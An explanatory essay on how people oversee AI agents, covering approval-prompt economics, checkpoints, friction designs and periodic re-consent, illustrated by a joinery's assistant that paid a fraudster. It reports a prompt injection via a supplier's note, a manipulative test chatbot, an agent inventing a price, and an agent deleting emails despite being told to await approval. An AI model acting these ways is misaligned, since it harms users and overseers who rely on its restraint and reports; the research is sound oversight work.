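Let p be the chance that an action causes harm, L the loss if it does, q the catch rate and c the cost of interrupting the overseer. Without a prompt, the expected loss is p × L. With a prompt, the overseer stops a share q of the harmful actions, so the expected loss falls by p × L × q, but each interruption costs c. Asking is therefore worthwhile if

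p × L × q > c

As a simplified example, suppose a coding agent wants to run a command that has a 1 in 2,000 chance of doing $10,000 of damage, for an expected loss of $5. If the developer catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's paid testers did, an approval prompt prevents $0.68 of that loss on average. Fifteen seconds of a developer's time at $100 an hour costs $0.42, so the prompt is only just worth showing.

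Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts caught only about 5%. At that rate, the same prompt prevents $0.25 of loss, less than it costs.

Asking for approval more often can reduce total protection. Suppose the agent runs 20 of these commands a day, and prompts for them prevent $13.60 of losses. The firm then adds prompts for 220 harmless actions, and the catch rate drops to 5%. The 20 risky prompts now prevent only $5 of losses, while the cost of answering all the prompts rises from about $8 to $100. This assumes that the extra prompts cause the drop, which the testers' results suggest but don't prove.

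Reading time is only part of the cost of an interruption. If developers refuse 3% of prompts, nearly all of them for safe actions, and each mistaken refusal wastes two minutes, these refusals add about $0.10 per prompt. Another six seconds to get back to the previous job would use up the rest of the $0.68.

The table applies the rule to the joinery, using invented risks and losses, a catch rate of 60% and the manager's cost of €40 an hour.

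| Action | Chance of harm | Loss | Value of asking | Cost of asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the inbox | 1 in 1,000 | €1 | under €0.01 | €0.17 (15 seconds) | No |
| Change one price | 1 in 100 | €20 | €0.12 | €0.17 (15 seconds) | No |
| Pay €8,400 to the account on file | 1 in 5,000 | €8,400 | €1.01 | €0.67 (1 minute) | Yes |
| Pay €8,400 to a new account | 1 in 50 | €8,400 | €100.80 | €10 (15-minute phone check) | Yes |

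A wrong price does little harm because the spreadsheet keeps earlier versions. Making more actions reversible is therefore an easy way to reduce the number of approval prompts.

The chance of harm is the hardest number to estimate. The assistant thought the forged email was real, so its estimate for that payment would have been far too low. A fixed rule such as "ask whenever the account number is new" doesn't depend on the assistant's judgment. Asking also makes sense when the possible loss is very large, even without a good estimate. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (a business's live systems), even though it has made automated checks the default.

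Few actions may need this treatment. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents and judged only 0.8% irreversible. At that rate, the manager would see about two prompts in the morning instead of 240. The joinery's number would probably be higher, because nearly half of the sample was software engineering, while sending emails and payments is a large part of processing invoices.

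### Checks during a long task

The rule treats each action separately, but an early mistake can spoil all the work that follows. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) calculates when an agent should pause for a check so that the whole task takes as little time as possible.

The researchers first watched eight people use agents. Participants typically looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, went back through the steps to find the first error. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

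The model turns this pattern into a calculation. If the person has verified everything up to step i, and the next check is at step j, the expected time to finish is the sum of:

- the time to confirm the work at step j
- the chance that the work is correct, multiplied by the expected time to finish from step j
- for each step where the first error could be, the chance that it is there, multiplied by the time to find it, correct it, redo the work since and finish the task

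A program works backwards from the last step, which is always checked, and finds the best next checkpoint from every earlier step. In one example, five steps have success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and confirming, diagnosing and redoing a step each take the same time. Once the person has verified step 1, the quickest schedule is to check steps 2, 3 and 5.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. The model's checkpoints reduced the average task time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds with a single check at the end to 229 seconds. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the checkpoints. Checkpoints shortened tasks by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late.

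The model assumes that a person who checks the work can always tell whether it is correct, but even in the first, eight-person study, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. The simulated agent was also designed to be unreliable. It got about 90% of steps right, so it would complete a whole task correctly only about a third of the time. An agent that got 99.9% of steps right would complete a 16-step task correctly 98% of the time, and stopping it midway would rarely save any time.

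For the joinery, the bigger problem is that the model includes only time. Paying a fraudster takes a few seconds, and the assistant can't redo the payment. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding money and risk to the model. They also suggest studying checks that are mandatory for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

### Letting the agent decide when to ask

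In Zhou and colleagues' model, a separate scheduler decides when to pause. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies an agent that learns when to pause. At each step, the agent either acts ("play") or defers to the human ("ask"), while the human simultaneously chooses whether to let the action through ("trust") or examine it ("oversee"). She can change or stop an action only if the agent asks and she oversees.

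Overman and Bayati deliberately excluded overrides to study what gives an agent a reason to defer. Safety in the game therefore depends on the agent's willingness to ask, whereas a stop button outside the agent's reach doesn't depend on that willingness.

Their main theorem is that if an agent benefits from switching from "ask" to "play" in some situation, the switch can't make the human worse off. This depends on two assumptions:

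- The interaction is a "Markov potential game". Whenever one player alone changes their behaviour, their gain or loss equals the change in a single shared score.
- Asking is a burden. Leaving aside the shared score, the human never benefits from getting more questions.

The proof is that if the agent gains by switching to "play", the shared score must have risen, and the human's outcome changes by the same amount plus the effect of getting fewer questions. Under the second assumption, that effect can't be negative.

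A designer can satisfy both assumptions by giving the agent and the human the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. The theorem then becomes almost true by definition, because the agent and the human always gain or lose together. This version also leads back to the approval rule. In one of the paper's simulations, the penalty is 50 points for an unsafe action, 0.1 for asking and 0.1 for overseeing. Ignoring later effects, a check with a combined penalty of 0.2 is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of an unsafe action by more than 0.2/50, or 0.4 percentage points.

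The theorem offers little protection to an overseer who has stopped reading the approval requests. If the manager approves everything, the fraudster gets the money whether or not the assistant asks her. Asking only takes up her time, so she is no worse off when the assistant stops.

The guarantee also weakens if the agent's interests differ from the human's. Suppose each player's reward can differ from a common reward by up to κ per step. A switch that benefits the agent could then lower the human's total reward by up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ measures how much future steps count. With γ at 0.99, that is 400κ, so small differences per step could add up to a large loss in a long task.

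Overman and Bayati tested the idea on 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as email and payment services. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky points and only 3.9% of safe ones. However, a language model played the human, and oversight at a risky point always prevented harm in the simulation. The experiment shows that two AI models can learn to coordinate their checks, but it doesn't show that an agent would ask at the right moments when its overseer is a busy person.

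### Actions, batches and plans

One approval can cover more than one action. The joinery's assistant might collect 30 price changes in a table with the old and new prices side by side, where the misread price for oak would stand out. In the earlier table, a separate prompt for each change wasn't worth its cost. Reading all 30 changes as a batch would take two minutes and cost €1.33, and at the same catch rate it would prevent €3.60 of losses. Batches suit similar actions that can wait. The manager needs to be able to reject a single row, or she may accept one bad price to avoid holding up 29 good ones.

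A plan covers the whole task before it starts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, and takes this as a sign that users scrutinize plans more.

People plausibly review plans more carefully than permission prompts, because plans are in ordinary language, appear less often, and are easy to change before the work starts. But a plan also gives them more decisions to object to. If a plan bundled 16 independent decisions and users objected to each 3% of the time, they would reject 39% of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶) without being any more careful. Many rejections may also reflect a change of mind or a preference for another approach, rather than a mistake by the agent. To find out whether people catch more harm in plans, researchers would have to plant dangerous steps in them, as Anthropic did with individual commands.

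People may also accept an agent's judgment on the choices within a plan. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and professional analysts went with that option 86% of the time.

Even a careful reader can't catch a problem that arises after she approves the plan. If the manager approves the payment to the timber merchant at eight o'clock and the forged email arrives at nine, the plan was fine when she read it. The assistant should have to ask again when a detail she relied on changes, such as the account number.

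### Showing the consequence

Sometimes an action is harmful only because of what came before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called "report.csv". It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so a prompt that shows only this step gives no reason to refuse.

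Their alternative shows the user's original restriction, the exact action and a statement of its combined effect, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The statement links to the recorded events behind it so the reviewer can check it. Software that tracks where each file's contents came from produces the statement, without relying on the agent's own account.

Hossain and colleagues compared four kinds of prompt with 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer judged six harmful and six harmless requests.

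| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

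Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising it better was associated with a further drop from 32.5% to 24.2%, but this could be due to chance. The adjusted drop was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests whether they saw the log or the consequence view.

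Under the approval rule, a better prompt can justify a longer interruption. At $100 an hour, a 33.2-second interruption costs $0.92. If the expected loss is $5, a reviewer who catches 75.8% of harmful requests prevents $3.79 of that loss. But half of the requests in the study were harmful, and people usually catch a smaller share when harmful requests are rare. If the catch rate fell to 15%, the prompt would prevent only $0.75 of the loss, less than the interruption costs.

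The participants also saw accurate statements. In a separate test, the tracking software detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so a real reviewer would sometimes see a reassuring summary of a harmful action. Hossain and colleagues want to test whether people notice when the summary is wrong.

### Finding errors in an agent's record

Instead of approving steps as they happen, a person can review the agent's record afterwards. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this approach, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an interface that shows a web-browsing agent's steps with explanations and screenshots.

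One task in the initial study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual Seattle Aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent made up an estimate of the youth price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three of those participants noticed. The information was in the record, but the record was long and repetitive.

The researchers then tried shorter summaries of finished tasks. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though the two designs were tested on different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this, because an agent can choose sensible steps and still carry one out badly.

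The last study tested a new design that linked the requirements and assumptions to the full record. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new design and 271 with the old one. They judged 77% of all answers correctly with the new design and 73% with the old one, but that difference is too small to mean much with 12 people. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident on average with the new design (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6).

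Some of that confidence may have come from the green ticks beside each requirement. The researchers added the ticks by hand based on the agent's record, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as complete still got a tick. At the joinery, a summary showing "bank details verified" with a tick could be worse than no summary. A more useful summary would list "assumed that the new account belongs to the merchant" among the assumptions.

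### Approving less and interrupting more

Experienced users of Claude Code seem to move away from step-by-step approval. In Anthropic's February 2026 data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

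Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. It argues that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical and says that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

The figures fit either reading. A user who approves each step can correct the agent by denying a request, but a user who has turned off approval has to interrupt, so some of the increase may be interruptions replacing denials. Anthropic also measured interruptions per turn. If turns without approval contain more actions, experienced users could be interrupting more turns while stopping a smaller share of actions.

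Many interruptions had little to do with preventing harm. Claude classified 32% of them as supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% as responses to Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. The data don't show how many harmful actions people stopped or how many they missed.

When an agent asks a question, a person gets another chance to intervene. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. It may also fail to ask when it is confident but wrong, as the joinery's assistant was about the forged email.

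Intervention can replace approval only if someone notices the problem, has a working way to stop the agent, and uses it before the damage is permanent. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a case in which noticing wasn't enough. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had told the agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete but wait for her approval. It started deleting them anyway. She noticed and told it to stop, but couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

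The manager at the joinery could reasonably stop approving changes to the price list if she can see them and restore the old prices. She can't do the same with a payment that leaves the bank within seconds. The firm could give her time to intervene by holding payments to new accounts until the next morning and letting her cancel them from her phone, but somebody would still have to call the merchant.

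## Deliberate friction at the moment of decision

Holding a payment until the next morning gives the office manager time to change her mind, but she has no reason to change it if she never thought about the payment. Deliberate friction is a step that a designer adds to make her think about the payment before she approves it.

Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions. Doctors have used them for years, including checklists, compulsory pauses before a diagnosis, and a requirement to rule out an alternative. They suit people who know enough to get the answer right but settle on an answer too early. The manager, for example, knew how to check an account number but didn't do it.

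Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They argue that people rarely weigh each suggestion separately, and instead decide whether to follow the AI based on a general impression of how good it is. Explanations can make this worse, because people may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. A forcing step interrupts this habit by making people form their own judgement, which can then conflict with the AI's answer.

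### Six kinds of friction

Most experiments with friction last less than an hour, so claims about how each kind becomes a habit are largely inference. The joinery examples here are illustrations.

One option is to have the manager work out which invoices are due, and for how much, before she sees the AI's list. This is meant to reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. But it also returns much of the work she delegated, so she may soon start entering careless guesses, knowing the AI's list comes next. She may also become attached to her own answer and dismiss a correct one. De Brito Duarte and Campos, in *Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, warn that forcing functions can reduce some biases while making others worse.

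A forced wait is a simpler form of friction. The prompt appears, but the recommendation stays hidden or the "approve" button stays grey for 30 seconds. The delay is meant to prevent haste, in the hope that the reviewer will form her own view in the meantime, but nothing makes her do so. After a week she will probably carry on with a phone call and click when the time is up.

The assistant can also withhold its recommendation until she asks for it. This is meant to reduce needless reliance, and it avoids the resistance people sometimes feel when unrequested advice contradicts them. It stops helping once she clicks "See AI's suggestion" every time out of habit. It also suits agents poorly, because a request to pay €8,400 already shows what the agent recommends. The assistant could withhold only its judgment that the invoice and the bank details match.

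If she has to state a reason, she writes a sentence on why the payment is right. This targets approvals given without a reason, because putting an argument into words can expose a gap in it. Her reasons will probably become less informative over time, going from "invoice matches" in the first week to "ok" in the third.

The interface can replace the single "approve" button with several options, such as paying the new account, paying the account on file, or holding the payment and phoning the merchant. This is meant to make the reviewer consider options other than the one the assistant proposed. But if the same option is nearly always right, the reviewer will learn where it is on the screen and may click it without considering the others.

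Finally, some software makes people type a confirmation, such as the name of a folder they are about to delete. This catches slips, like deleting the wrong folder, but does little about false beliefs. The manager would type "timber merchant" correctly and still pay the fraudster. Copying a word from the screen also soon becomes automatic. Asking for something that isn't on the screen would be better, such as the name of the person at the merchant's office who confirmed the new account. The manager could still approve the payment without checking, but she would have to lie by inventing a name instead of just clicking.

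### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested the first three kinds of friction on 199 people recruited online. Each question showed a photograph of a meal. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then choose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was right three-quarters of the time. When it was wrong, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

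Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click to see the advice. Results didn't differ reliably among these three forcing designs, so the table combines them. The table covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
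| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Friction more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong. But people with no AI did far better on the same questions, so friction recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

Friction also made almost no difference to accuracy over all questions. People did much better with it when the AI was wrong, so they must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The table implies that they answered about 67% of those questions correctly with friction and 72% without it, although a gap that small could be due to chance. If these figures are accurate, friction increases the number of correct answers only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

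Few firms would let an assistant pay bills if it were wrong that often. However, counting correct answers gives every mistake equal weight, and some mistakes are worse than others for the joinery. Wrongly refusing a payment leads to a phone call, while wrongly approving one can cost €8,400. Friction can therefore be worthwhile for payments even if it makes the manager wrong slightly more often.

The study's ratings only partly support the claim it is usually cited for, that people dislike the friction that helps them. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports the study as showing that dislike. Asked on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system often, people averaged 3.62 with friction and 3.78 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They did find the designs with friction more complex. Liking and trust also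 tended to be lower where people did better against wrong advice, which is a problem for any company that chooses its designs by customer ratings.

### Friction on plans

An agent's user often has to judge a whole plan rather than one suggestion. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review five AI-written plans for writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up council meeting minutes, and the text that resulted from each plan. The researchers planted errors in three of the plans: a wrong step, a missing step and some irrelevant steps.

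One group had to pick a step the AI had proposed and work out the assumptions behind it. Another had to name the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both exercises, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who asked "what if" accepted it most often. That difference was statistically reliable, but neither group differed reliably from the people who just clicked "Proceed". The paper's conclusion that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore too strong.

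An analysis in the appendix, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, reverses the main result. It estimates accuracy at 33% for the assumptions group and 52% for the group without friction. It also reverses the main text's finding about which tasks people got right more often. The analysis may have accidentally counted wrong answers as right ones, in which case it would support the main text. Ghosh and colleagues describe the two analyses as consistent and don't explain the reversal.

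Participants rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either one alone, but the combination didn't detectably reduce overreliance. An employer who chose the version staff found most helpful would have picked one that wasn't shown to reduce it.

The researchers also interviewed 12 other people as they worked, and one case shows how the assumptions exercise is meant to help. A participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to begin checking it. The exercise sent them back to the plan, where they noticed that the AI had assumed access to information that wasn't in the source material. At the joinery, the equivalent would be noticing that the payment plan depends on the email about new bank details really having come from the merchant.

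### A warning that worked better without homework

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested friction during conversations with a chatbot. In the experiment, 150 people used the chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The chatbot tried to manipulate them at ten set points, for example by flattering them or praising a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. When a separate AI model monitoring the conversation detected manipulation, a cartoon dog on the screen barked and displayed a warning.

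One group could dismiss the warning, while another had to write a reply to it before continuing. The researchers predicted that the written reply would give the strongest protection.

| | Followed the manipulative suggestion |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise beforehand | 59.3% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

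Only the dismissable warning differed reliably from no warning. In the hotel example, half of the people without a warning chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw a warning they could dismiss. With 30 people in each group, the study was too small to establish that the written reply made the warning less effective, but there was no sign that the reply helped.

The number of warnings may be part of the reason. The detector's error figures imply that each person got about 13 warnings in 28 chatbot replies, about four of them when no manipulation was planned. Writing 13 responses in half an hour is a chore, and the software accepted any text. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing used up attention people needed for the conversation, but they didn't measure attention.

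The warnings didn't make people more likely to report manipulation, and eighty percent of all participants never flagged a manipulative message. So the dismissable warning changed what people chose without making them noticeably better at recognising what the chatbot was doing. That is good enough for choosing a hotel, but it would be less reassuring in an overseer, who may one day have to spot a problem that triggers no warning.

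Both this trial and the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and neither let it act on anyone's files or accounts. They are evidence about how people read AI output, so applying their findings to an agent's permission prompts is an extrapolation.

### When friction fails

Poonsiriwong and colleagues summarize a study by Vejandla and co-authors (2026) in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with help from a biased AI. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the effect of the AI's bias on their decisions, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites research in which forcing functions made automation bias worse.

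One plausible reason for the mixed results is that friction makes people think harder without giving them any more knowledge. In the meal experiment, people could see the rice in the photograph. But a short description of a stranger in crisis may not contain anything that would help someone judge whether the AI is right, however long they look at it.

Two lines of research fit this account. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five experiments with 731 people in which an AI's explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) describes two more experiments, in which 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people who saw only part of the AI's explanation and had to work out the rest relied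 on wrong answers less than people who saw no explanation, but more than people who saw the full one.

It may therefore be better to change what the AI tells people. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read summaries of calls to a crisis hotline and chose whether to send medical help or the police. A biased AI swayed their decisions when it recommended what to do, but their decisions stayed unbiased when it only flagged a risk of violence. Similarly, the joinery's prompt would read "account number changed this morning" instead of "ready to pay".

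Even the wording of a general warning can matter. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) describes simulated medical tasks in which people followed fewer wrong suggestions if they had read how often the AI was wrong, rather than how often it was right. Reading such a warning takes a few seconds at the start and adds no time afterwards.

### Warnings that change their appearance

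People respond less and less to a signal they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. Security researchers have studied this for years because computer users see so many warnings. Their best-known remedy is to vary how a warning looks, for example by changing its colours, layout or images.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance and co-authors tracked people's brain activity and eye movements over a five-day working week, then ran a three-week field experiment with warnings about the permissions that phone apps request. In both studies, people paid less attention to the warnings over time. Varying the warnings' appearance slowed the decline but didn't stop it, as Poonsiriwong and colleagues also note. After three weeks, people who saw varied warnings still heeded them more often than people who saw the standard ones.

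The three-week result is encouraging, but the period is short. The joinery's manager might answer payment prompts for years, and a designer can redraw a box in only a limited number of ways. Varying the prompts can help her notice them, but she could notice one and still not know that the account was a fraudster's. Variation also weakens security, because a forged prompt is harder to recognise if genuine ones look different every time.

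Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a study in which designs that temporarily blocked a risky choice made people two to three times as likely to make an informed decision. In another study they cite, people ignored warnings much less often when the warnings appeared at a quieter moment than when the same warnings interrupted a task. This second result suggests an easy change for the joinery. The assistant could collect payment requests and show them at a time the manager has chosen, so that none arrives while she is on the phone to a customer.

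### AI systems that disagree on purpose

Two recent proposals would build friction into the AI's answer itself. La Rosa and Beretta (2025), in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, describe four kinds of "frictional AI":

- cautious systems, which offer several options with a confidence score for each, or decline to answer a question that is too hard
- opposed systems, which argue for different options
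- systems that hold back their advice, as in the meal experiment
- systems that show the most similar past cases alongside each option

Their own contribution is to ask how friction should work in large organisations, where many people and AI systems depend on one another. They suggest adjusting the type and strength of friction to each person's authority, and revising it as results come in. For instance, a delay that would be harmless in a planning office may be dangerous in a disaster control room.

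*Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea of opposed systems into "scaffolded cognitive friction". Several AI agents, at least one acting as devil's advocate, would examine a question, and the user would see their disagreement instead of an agreed summary. The user would then have to decide between them and justify the choice. For the suspicious payment, one agent might argue that the invoice matches the order, while another might point out that the only evidence for the new bank details is a single email.

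Neither proposal includes a test of its design. La Rosa and Beretta acknowledge a lack of data from real-world use and warn that too much friction can cause frustration and habituation. Xu and colleagues used software to sort 1,223 research papers. In early 2026, 67.3% of the papers aimed to make AI easier to use and 13.1% defended human judgement. The count shows what researchers are interested in, but it doesn't test whether arguing agents would help anyone decide.

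The manager will learn to ignore the devil's advocate if it objects to every payment, just as she learned to click "approve". If it objects only when it finds a problem, it is a warning system, and its value depends on how often it is right.

### Who bears the cost

Friction slows every safe action to catch a few dangerous ones. A 30-second wait on all 240 of the morning's prompts would take the manager two hours, so it is unworkable as a general rule. Whether a delay makes sense for a particular action depends on the same quantities that determine whether to prompt the manager at all.

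Her time costs €40 an hour, so a 30-second wait costs €0.33. With the invented risks used earlier, an €8,400 payment to the account on file has an expected loss of €1.68, so the wait pays for itself only if it raises her catch rate by 20 percentage points. The improvement in the meal experiment was about that large. For a payment of the same size to a new account, the expected loss is €168, so the wait is worthwhile even if it raises her catch rate by only 0.2 points.

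Keeping friction to such cases also makes people less likely to abandon it. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist quoted by Communications of the ACM, expects professionals in fields such as healthcare to put up with demanding systems but consumers to stop using them. This is his judgement rather than a measured result, although the many Claude Code users who switch off permission prompts give it some support. A firm can stop its staff from removing a safeguard, but someone using an assistant at home can switch to a product without one, and competition gives companies a reason to offer such a product.

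Friction may also help people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't, though in the study by Buçinca and colleagues it took both groups the same extra time. When the AI was wrong, both groups improved by a similar amount at spotting the right ingredient to remove. On the harder task of also finding the best replacement, friction raised the first group's score from 2% to 11% and the second group's from 3% to about 6%. The second group's increase could be due to chance.

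One response is to adapt the friction to the person. According to Communications of the ACM, the same Harvard group has built a system that uses test questions to gauge how heavily someone relies on the AI, and intervenes more with those who rely on it most. At the joinery, the "approve" button for new accounts might work at once for someone who regularly phones suppliers, but stay locked for others until they enter the details of a call. The software would need a fair record of who had checked what, and the manager would have to accept that her assistant kept one.

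## Periodic re-consent

Friction slows individual decisions, but most of what the joinery's assistant is allowed to do depends on one decision the office manager made when she set it up. Suppose that in March she gave it access to the inbox, the shared files and the bank account. By December the developer has replaced the language model and added a browser. The assistant has stored nine months of notes about customers and suppliers, and the manager has stopped processing invoices by hand. The permission from March still applies, and nobody has asked her whether she would give it again.

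Bucci, Caballero and Karp call a permission with no end date a "standing grant" in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group that develops digital identity standards. They warn that standing grants accumulate and outlast the reasons for them. One result is "ghost execution", in which an agent keeps acting on valid credentials after the job they were meant for is over. If the manager gave the assistant access to the bank account only to clear a backlog, no software will detect that the backlog is gone.

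Re-consent means that an assistant's authority ends unless someone renews it. It has no standard form for AI assistants, so the joinery's version here is an illustration. Similar approaches have been tried in medicine, banking and phone software.

### When to ask again

The simplest trigger is elapsed time. A fixed date is crude, but it allows for changes that no software records, such as the manager's fading skill. If a permission stops being justified on a random day, it stays in force for half the renewal period on average, which is about 45 days with a 90-day term and six months with a yearly one. Four 20-minute renewals a year would cost the joinery about €53 of the manager's time. Bucci and colleagues treat expiry dates only as a practical safeguard. They think authority should end as soon as its justification does, even on the second day.

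A change in capability is another reason to ask for consent again. With the same permissions, a new model may act on emails that the old one skipped because it couldn't interpret them. But developers update models often, and asking after every small update would wear people out, so the firm needs to use capability audits to tell which updates matter.

The last trigger is wider scope, such as a new tool or a higher spending limit, which the manager should agree to before the new access begins. A new tool can also change what the old permissions allow. An assistant that can both read the inbox and use a browser can request a password reset for one of the firm's online accounts and then click the link that arrives by email, which it couldn't do with either permission alone. Bucci and colleagues warn about such combinations, so adding the browser is a reason to reconsider access to the inbox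 too.

### A renewal at the joinery

Suppose the assistant's authority runs for 90 days and ends in mid-December. Two weeks earlier, the manager receives a page that lists what has changed: a new model since November, a browser, and a memory that now includes notes on 300 customers. A table below the list shows what the assistant did and what went wrong. Its figures come from the bank and the file system rather than from the assistant, which would have recorded the payment to the fraudster as a success.

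| Permission | Use since September | What went wrong | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the inbox | Daily | Believed a forged email | Renew |
| Edit the price list | 61 changes | One wrong price, since restored | Renew |
| Pay accounts on file | 140 payments | Nothing | Renew |
| Pay new accounts | 3 payments | €8,400 went to a fraudster | End |
| Open the personnel folder | Never | Nothing | End |
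| Use a browser | New | – | Narrow: suppliers' public pages only, no logging in |

She can renew, narrow or end each permission separately. If one button covered everything, she would have to give up the inbox searches to stop payments to new accounts, and she would probably keep both.

If she doesn't answer, the permissions lapse. If they continued, her silence would count as agreement, and the page would do little more than inform her. Bucci and colleagues similarly argue that a system that can't confirm an agent's authority should refuse the action, unless its designers have justified an exception in advance, for instance because stopping would do more harm than continuing.

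After a lapse, the assistant could still list invoices and draft payments, but it couldn't send money. The firm also has to plan for holidays. Bucci and colleagues distinguish a person who is away for a while, whose earlier instructions still hold, from one who has stopped responding, whose authority passes to someone chosen beforehand. The manager could name the owner as her deputy.

### Asking patients again

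Medical researchers have a similar problem because they store blood samples and data for decades, and people can't give informed consent to uses that nobody has thought of yet. *Respecting Autonomy Over Time* describes one argument that consent should therefore be the start of a relationship rather than a "snapshot".

Cote, Harrison and colleagues (2014), in *Re-contacting participants for inclusion in the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP)*, asked 1,833 people from old lung cancer studies for permission to put their genetic data in a US government database. They compare their results with those of ACT, a study of ageing. *An Update From the Pediatric Proton Consortium Registry* describes a smaller case, in which a Boston hospital asked former child patients to consent for themselves when they became adults.

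| | People asked | Agreed | Refused | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer studies | 1,833 | 42.3% | 5.3% | 52.4% |
| ACT | 1,340 | 86.5% | 11.3% | 2.2% |
| Former child patients | 28 | 21.4% | 7.1% | 71.4% |

ACT had stayed in touch with its participants, whereas some people in the lung cancer studies hadn't heard from the researchers for ten years. The researchers couldn't find 37% of them. Another 13.7% said they would return the form but never did, and Cote and colleagues suspect that some of them were politely refusing. Nearly half of the people whose call records included any conversation had forgotten taking part.

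Of the 1,058 people in the lung cancer studies who didn't agree, only 98 said no. A rule that authority lapses by default would therefore have mostly affected people who had made no decision. The Boston hospital had such a rule at first and removed anyone who didn't respond to three attempts. It later reversed the rule, so people who don't respond now stay enrolled.

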